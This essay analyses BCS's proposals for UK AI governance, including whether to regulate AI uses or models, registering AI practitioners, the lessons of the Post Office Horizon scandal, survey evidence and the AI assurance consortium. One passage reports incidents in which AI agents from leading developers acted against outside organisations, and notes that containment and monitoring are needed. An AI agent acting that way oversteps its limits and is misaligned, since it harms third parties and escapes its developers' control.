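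The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the law clearer but did not close this gap. It replaced Article 22 with rules that generally allow organisations to fully automate significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The safeguards still cover only decisions based at least partly on personal data, so they would not protect the clinics' patients. They also cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they would not apply to the fraud system if an officer genuinely considered each case.

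The Commons committee, by then the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, went further than BCS on legislation. In an interim report in August 2023, it called for a tightly focused AI bill. In its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), it said the next government should be ready to legislate if existing regulators and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It shared BCS's concern about regulators' capacity and judged that the £10 million ministers had promised them was too little.

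### Regulating uses or models

BCS recommended regulating uses of AI, and there is a good case for doing so. Harm usually depends on context, and a medical regulator knows more about misread scans than a general AI regulator would. The approach works less well for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which one company trains and thousands of others adapt to different purposes. No sector regulator is clearly in charge until someone chooses a purpose. The organisation using the model is then responsible for it, but usually cannot see how the developer trained it or correct a fault inside it. A criminal who uses a model to plan a cyberattack may have no dealings with any regulated organisation.

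In its 2022 evidence, BCS wanted organisations to be able to govern "complex software supply chains", in which suppliers in several countries keep changing the components. On this view, a general-purpose model is another component that the organisation using it must check. A large bank might manage this by demanding test results from the developer, but a small charity probably could not.

BCS had already noticed a similar difficulty in health care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidance, wanted to publish clinical logic that many companies could build into their software, but the medicines regulator did not distinguish the logic from the finished software containing it. An error in the shared logic could spread to every product built on it, as a fault in a general-purpose model can.

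On its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page, BCS now recommends aligning UK AI governance with the European Union's AI Act. The Act regulates many uses of AI according to their risk, but it also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. Full alignment would therefore mean regulating models as well as uses. BCS may intend something weaker, since in 2022 it was concerned that differences between British and European rules would make it harder for UK companies to compete. Few organisations can train the most powerful models, as Nyamande noted, so supervising their developers would at least be feasible.

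In July 2024, the UK government accepted the case for regulating AI models and said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful ones. Campaigners in Parliament were still asking for an AI law on 4 June 2026, when Lord Holmes called for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now" (Hansard, 2026). Holmes had been a member of the Lords committee that rejected blanket AI regulation in 2018.

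### The 2026 evidence on AI and work

In April 2026 BCS gave evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee's inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. Its *Submission to the Business and Trade Committee Call for Evidence* (2026) relied mainly on BCS's own 2025 survey of technology leaders and professionals. In the survey, 61% of the senior leaders named AI as the deepest skills gap, up from 59% a year earlier, a rise small enough to be chance. Only 5% of leaders and professionals expected their organisation to have enough resources for its priorities in 2025.

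BCS also gave figures by sector, with IT at 17%, customer services and health and social care at 14% each, and law and manufacturing at 2%. It first said they showed where organisations were deploying AI, but later described the low ones as levels of "perceived impact". The figures probably record opinions about where AI matters most, so they cannot show how many organisations use it. They were also 15 months old when the committee received them, and BCS offered to present newer results in person.

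BCS said that organisations were mainly using AI to enhance people's work, although its respondents expected job losses in routine and mid-level roles, particularly in IT and customer services. It wanted employers to redesign jobs, give staff time to learn, and consult them about which tasks to automate, because people may value tasks that look inefficient. It recommended short, flexible training through employers, trade unions and regional programmes. These are sensible measures for people who keep their jobs or move to similar ones. But BCS did not estimate how many jobs might disappear, and the committee would have needed that estimate to judge whether retraining would be enough.

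The submission also departs from BCS's position in 2022, when it argued for light-touch regulation because AI was still emerging. BCS now told MPs that digital systems and AI had become as significant to society as medicine, law and engineering, and that the people who design, deploy and manage AI systems should meet equivalent expectations of registration and accountability. It asked the government to support this, along with the AI assurance profession that ministers had begun to promote in their 2025 roadmap. Registration could cover the engineers who build general-purpose models, who often fall outside rules about particular uses, but the BCS code binds only the engineers, not their employers.

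## The campaign to register AI practitioners

Well before its April 2026 evidence to MPs, BCS wanted AI practitioners on a professional register, but its position has varied on who would have to join and whether the law should require them to.

### What BCS asks for

BCS's early demands were for licensing. While the Competition and Markets Authority was reviewing the AI market, BCS called for scientists who develop AI products to be licensed, according to Digital Watch's *Trust in the age of AI*. In *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, published after the November 2023 summit, BCS wrote that people in AI and other high-stakes roles should work "as licenced professionals". Tech Monitor reported that Rashik Parmar compared them with doctors, who can lose their place on the medical register, and asked "why shouldn't they be licensed and registered too?"

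In its June 2024 election manifesto, BCS called for anyone with a significant role in IT to register, including leaders who use technology in health, defence and other public services. Alastair Revell, then BCS president, asked the next government to make chartered status "a licence to practice in key areas of computing, like AI". He admitted BCS could expel people but "can't stop people from practising", according to UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off*.

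BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) focused on the public sector. It recommended making registration "an essential condition" of all public sector technology roles, including contractors', but elsewhere called it an "expectation" that would apply first to senior staff. On its current AI page, BCS asks the government to require AI practitioners to be "professionally registered (ideally Chartered)".

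These versions would have very different effects. A licence would need an Act of Parliament and would bind private companies. Making registration a condition of public employment would need no new law, because the government can choose whom it hires and buys from, but it would apply to private firms only when they supply the government. The 2026 version is the vaguest, since BCS does not define an AI practitioner, and the term could cover a researcher training a frontier model or an office manager setting up a chatbot.

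BCS expects registration to improve conduct in several ways. An employer can check the register to confirm that someone independent has assessed a candidate. An engineer under pressure to release an unsafe system can point to the code, which carries more weight than a personal opinion. The threat of removal, which Revell described as "sanctions with teeth", discourages misconduct.

This works only if the assessment covers the right skills, the professional body investigates promptly and employees can object without losing their jobs. BCS has recognised the risk to employees and asked for protected channels for whistleblowers. One respondent to its 2023 ethics survey had been reprimanded for raising an issue and threatened with dismissal for doing it again. Engprax's *Horizon IT Scandal British Computer Society role in scandal exposed* (2024) cites a poll of 280 British software engineers,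 in which 75% had faced retaliation the last time they reported wrongdoing. Engprax is a software audit firm and a critic of BCS, and its sample was small, but both surveys suggest that a code without legal protection would leave many engineers open to retaliation.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

BCS's main example is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office and installed in branches from 1999. Software faults could make a branch's accounts show money that the branch did not have. If the system recorded a £500 deposit twice, for instance, the subpostmaster running the branch would appear to have lost or stolen £500. From 2000 the Post Office prosecuted 736 staff based on Horizon data, according to WiredGov's *'Computer always right' law must be revisited* (2021), and some went to prison.

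In December 2019 a High Court judge found that the original Horizon system was not remotely robust and that its bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in April 2021 and has now cleared 111 in total.

These cases were hard to defend because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters therefore had to find faults in a system that Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled. Sam De Silva, who chairs BCS's law group, asked how people with no IT expertise "could be expected to prove this", as Business Biscuit reported. BCS called for an end to the presumption in May 2021 and again in January 2024.

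Revell said that IT professionals who work on critical systems should have to register, as surgeons do. He was speaking after Lee Castleton, a former subpostmaster, told a BCS audience how a legal battle over £25,000 had bankrupted him. "We can't be a wild west profession anymore", Revell said, according to BCS's *Learning from the Post Office Horizon IT scandal*. He acknowledged that other professions had also failed.

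However, Gareth Jenkins, a key technical witness for Horizon, already held the credentials that BCS recommends. He was a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on the system since 1996. In his *Witness Statement* for the case of Kim Wylie, published by the public inquiry, Jenkins (2012) described himself as a member of BCS, a Chartered Engineer and a Chartered IT Professional. He wrote that he fully believed Horizon would "accurately record all data that is submitted to it". He said he had not examined the data for the branch in this case. He accepted that outsiders could alter branch data remotely, but thought such a change "highly unlikely" to explain the case.

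Jenkins also gave evidence at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. The inquiry exhibit establishes Jenkins's status but not that of the other Fujitsu staff who gave evidence.

Jenkins's titles probably helped the prosecution. Engprax quotes a barrister's report to the Post Office saying that he used his credentials, "as he must", to be accepted as an expert witness. In a separate Engprax poll of 1,989 adults, the public was more likely to trust a Chartered Engineer than any of 15 other types of software engineer, including those with doctorates.

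Jenkins disputes much of the criticism. He told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that the Post Office had pressed him to make Horizon out to be "perfect", according to the BBC's *IT expert 'pressurised' by Post Office over evidence*. In the inquiry's transcript, *25 June 2024* (2024), he rejects the judge's finding on the original system and maintains that both versions generally worked well. In the inquiry's *Closing Submissions on Behalf of Gareth Jenkins* (2024), his lawyers placed his evidence within a "broader landscape of prosecutorial failures".

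If Jenkins believed Horizon was reliable, a rule against dishonesty would not have changed his evidence. An engineer skilled enough for chartered status can still misjudge a system he helped to build.

The threat of removal did not work well either. In January 2024 BCS promised to act under its code "once these cases conclude and report", according to Business Biscuit. Engprax, citing Computer Weekly, reports that Jenkins resigned his membership that November after being warned that he could face disciplinary action. BCS's bye-laws prevent members from leaving while it investigates them, so it had probably not opened a formal investigation. Jenkins had retired in 2015, so he would have lost little more than the letters after his name if BCS had expelled him.

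Licensing has not guaranteed quick discipline in the legal profession. The solicitors' regulator, the SRA (2026), is investigating Horizon without waiting for the inquiry's final report, but is still preparing enforcement action. The barristers' regulator, the Bar Standards Board (2026), had ten open investigations in April 2026, more than 15 years after Misra's trial. Junade Ali, who runs Engprax, argued in HackerNoon's *How we risk learning the wrong lessons from the Horizon IT scandal* (2024) that regulated bodies had failed throughout the scandal and that organisations needed a culture in which staff could raise the alarm. BCS replied that it was "not a regulatory body" and could discipline members only under its internal procedures.

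That reply is a fair argument for giving a register legal force. Compulsory registration might have helped if it had covered every engineer who knew about Horizon's bugs and given them somewhere outside Fujitsu to report the problems. But BCS's other proposal, to end the presumption about computers, would probably have helped more, because the Post Office would have had to show in each case that its system was reliable, whatever its witnesses believed.

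### What the public and BCS members want

For *Trustworthy Technology*, BCS commissioned YouGov to survey 2,202 UK adults online on 6 and 7 August 2025. YouGov weighted the results to represent the adult population. The main findings were:

- 85% agreed that IT staff "should be required to join a public register" if their systems affect the public, and that an independent code should bind them "like doctors or lawyers".
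- 82% agreed that people in AI roles with a high impact on others' lives should have to hold chartered or professionally registered status.
- 75% said they would trust an IT professional more for being on a register and following a code, including 21% who would trust them "a lot more".
- 50% thought an independent professional body such as BCS should be responsible for upholding standards.

These phrases come from BCS's account of the results, which summarises the questions instead of printing them in full. In the *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report*, the 82% figure refers to people being registered and "held to independent standards of competence and ethics", with no mention of chartered status. The two descriptions are close, but a respondent might support independent standards without wanting a chartered title as one way to meet them.

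BCS called the support for registration "irrefutable". The sample is good enough to show that most people like the idea, and 60% of respondents had experienced a major system outage, so many had reason to care. But the comparison with doctors and lawyers makes it easy to agree, because it can lead people to apply their trust in those professions to a register they know nothing about. As BCS reports it, the question also leaves out drawbacks, such as higher fees or slower recruitment, and alternatives, such as fining companies whose systems cause harm. A better test would have asked people to choose between registering staff, inspecting systems and penalising firms.

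The 75% figure measures trust, which is useful only if registered people deserve it. In the Horizon cases, courts trusted a chartered witness and convicted innocent people. Support for BCS's role is also weaker than it appears from the headline, because respondents could choose several answers. The UK government, at 46%, came close behind professional bodies, followed by employers at 42% and a dedicated digital or AI regulator at 41%.

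In a 2026 BCS survey of its members on AI skills and adoption, 35% named AI as the biggest skills gap and about seven in ten put it in their top three (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). Four in five wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics. O'Sullivan gives no sample size or response rate. The survey suggests demand for courses, which BCS sells, but members who want a course may not want a legal duty to register.

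### The assurance roadmap and the consortium

The UK government has taken up part of BCS's programme, for the people who assess AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, put the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with about 12,500 employees. It found the quality of assurance services unclear. Existing certificates were hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks certifiers.

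The government considered certifying individual assessors, the processes they use or the firms that employ them. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. It judged that setting up a regulated industry body and professional standard immediately "may be premature", and asked for a voluntary code first. BCS said its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap", and the government did cite BCS's call to register assurance professionals.

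In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, for an initial year. BCS Fellow Emma McGuigan chairs it, and BCS chief executive Sharron Gunn is vice-chair. The other members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches the social effects of AI), the computer scientist Wendy Hall, and Adam Leon Smith, who edited BCS's paper against a pause. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group.

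According to BCS, the consortium has five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

1. **Skills and competencies:** a framework setting out what assurance professionals need to know and be able to do.
2. **Ethics and registration:** a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering or recognising people who follow it.
3. **Information access:** a statement of what assessors need to see in order to do different kinds of work.
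4. **Data standards and international compatibility:** recommendations on which standards to adopt and how to make the British framework work abroad.
5. **Building the profession:** a vision paper and recommendations on growth and on the route to formal recognition.

Work on the code, the skills framework and the information map was under way by September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), which listed none of them as finished.

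The third workstream may matter most, because even a highly qualified assessor can't judge a model if its developer withholds the training data, test results or access to the system. The government found that firms often refuse such access to protect commercial secrets, and a code that binds only assessors gives developers no reason to grant it.

BCS compares AI assurance with financial auditing, but British law requires large companies to have their accounts audited and restricts who may audit them. No such general duty applies to AI systems, so developers can decline an assessment and assessors can ignore the code. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors and insurers are starting to ask about assurance and that buyers are writing AI governance into contracts. If these groups insisted on registered assessors, the voluntary scheme would become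 hard to avoid, but it would still leave out the people who build AI, whom BCS also wants to register.

Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, argued for making AI assurance a profession at a technology conference in Edinburgh on 24 September 2026. She said society had built rules around medicine, law and engineering after learning "what happens when expertise is untested or accountability is absent", and that AI assurance had reached a similar point. O'Sullivan reported that Logan cited recent incidents in which AI agents from leading developers had acted against outside organisations. These incidents are good evidence that advanced systems need independent scrutiny, but weaker evidence for a British register. Preventing them depends on how developers contain and monitor their agents, and a voluntary British scheme for assessors gives nobody the power to inspect those controls.

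### Objections to registration

Companies, more than individual engineers, decide which systems to release. A firm can overrule an employee who objects, or replace them. BCS says chief executives and boards should share accountability, and its 2024 manifesto would have required some leaders to register. If everyone qualified for a job had to follow the same code, a replacement would have the same reason to object. However, under BCS's current code, members must point out risks but do not have to refuse the work. Rules for companies would have to cover what the code does not. British financial regulators, for example, approve senior bank managers individually and can penalise them for failures in their area.

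Geography also limits the scheme, because a British register would miss most of the people who train the leading models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. The register could still cover people who choose, adapt and run AI in British hospitals, banks and government departments. There are many of them, because most organisations buy their AI, and their decisions affect whether a flawed system harms patients or benefit claimants. Registration is therefore better suited to the risks of everyday uses, which BCS has emphasised, than to extreme risks from frontier models.

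AI skills also go out of date quickly. Revell wanted registered people to renew their status regularly, and holders of BCS's chartered IT title already have to revalidate. But renewal helps only if the examiners keep up. In 2023, for example, BCS's advisers thought large language models were a distraction from better reasoning, and a syllabus based on that view would have needed rewriting within three years. Duties to be honest about test results or to work within one's competence last much longer, which is a reason to put conduct ahead of technical content.

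The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large American computing society, faced a similar question in the 1990s. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and the following year the ACM's council opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to solve problems with software quality and reliability. Critics also argued that the field had no settled body of knowledge on which to test applicants and that a licence could falsely reassure the public. American licensing boards introduced a national software engineering examination in 2013 but dropped it after 2019 because only 81 people had taken it.

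AI assurance has the same weakness today, since the government found no agreement on what combination of skills an assessor needs. The failure of the American licence shows mainly that an optional licence attracts few people, because most software jobs did not require it and engineers had little reason to sit the examination. It is therefore less damaging to BCS's case than it looks. A profession also doesn't need settled knowledge before it has a register. Britain began registering doctors nationally in 1858, before most of them accepted that germs cause disease. The register identified who was answerable for treatment, and medical training improved later.

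BCS would also gain members and fees from compulsory registration. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by having one body set the standard and several others assess applicants, as already happens in engineering under the Engineering Council. The consortium has members from outside BCS, but some have interests of their own, because UKAS charges for accreditation and the British Standards Institution sells certification. BCS leads the consortium, which will advise ministers and whose fifth workstream is to consider whether the new profession should use certification or registration. BCS expects to compete in that market.
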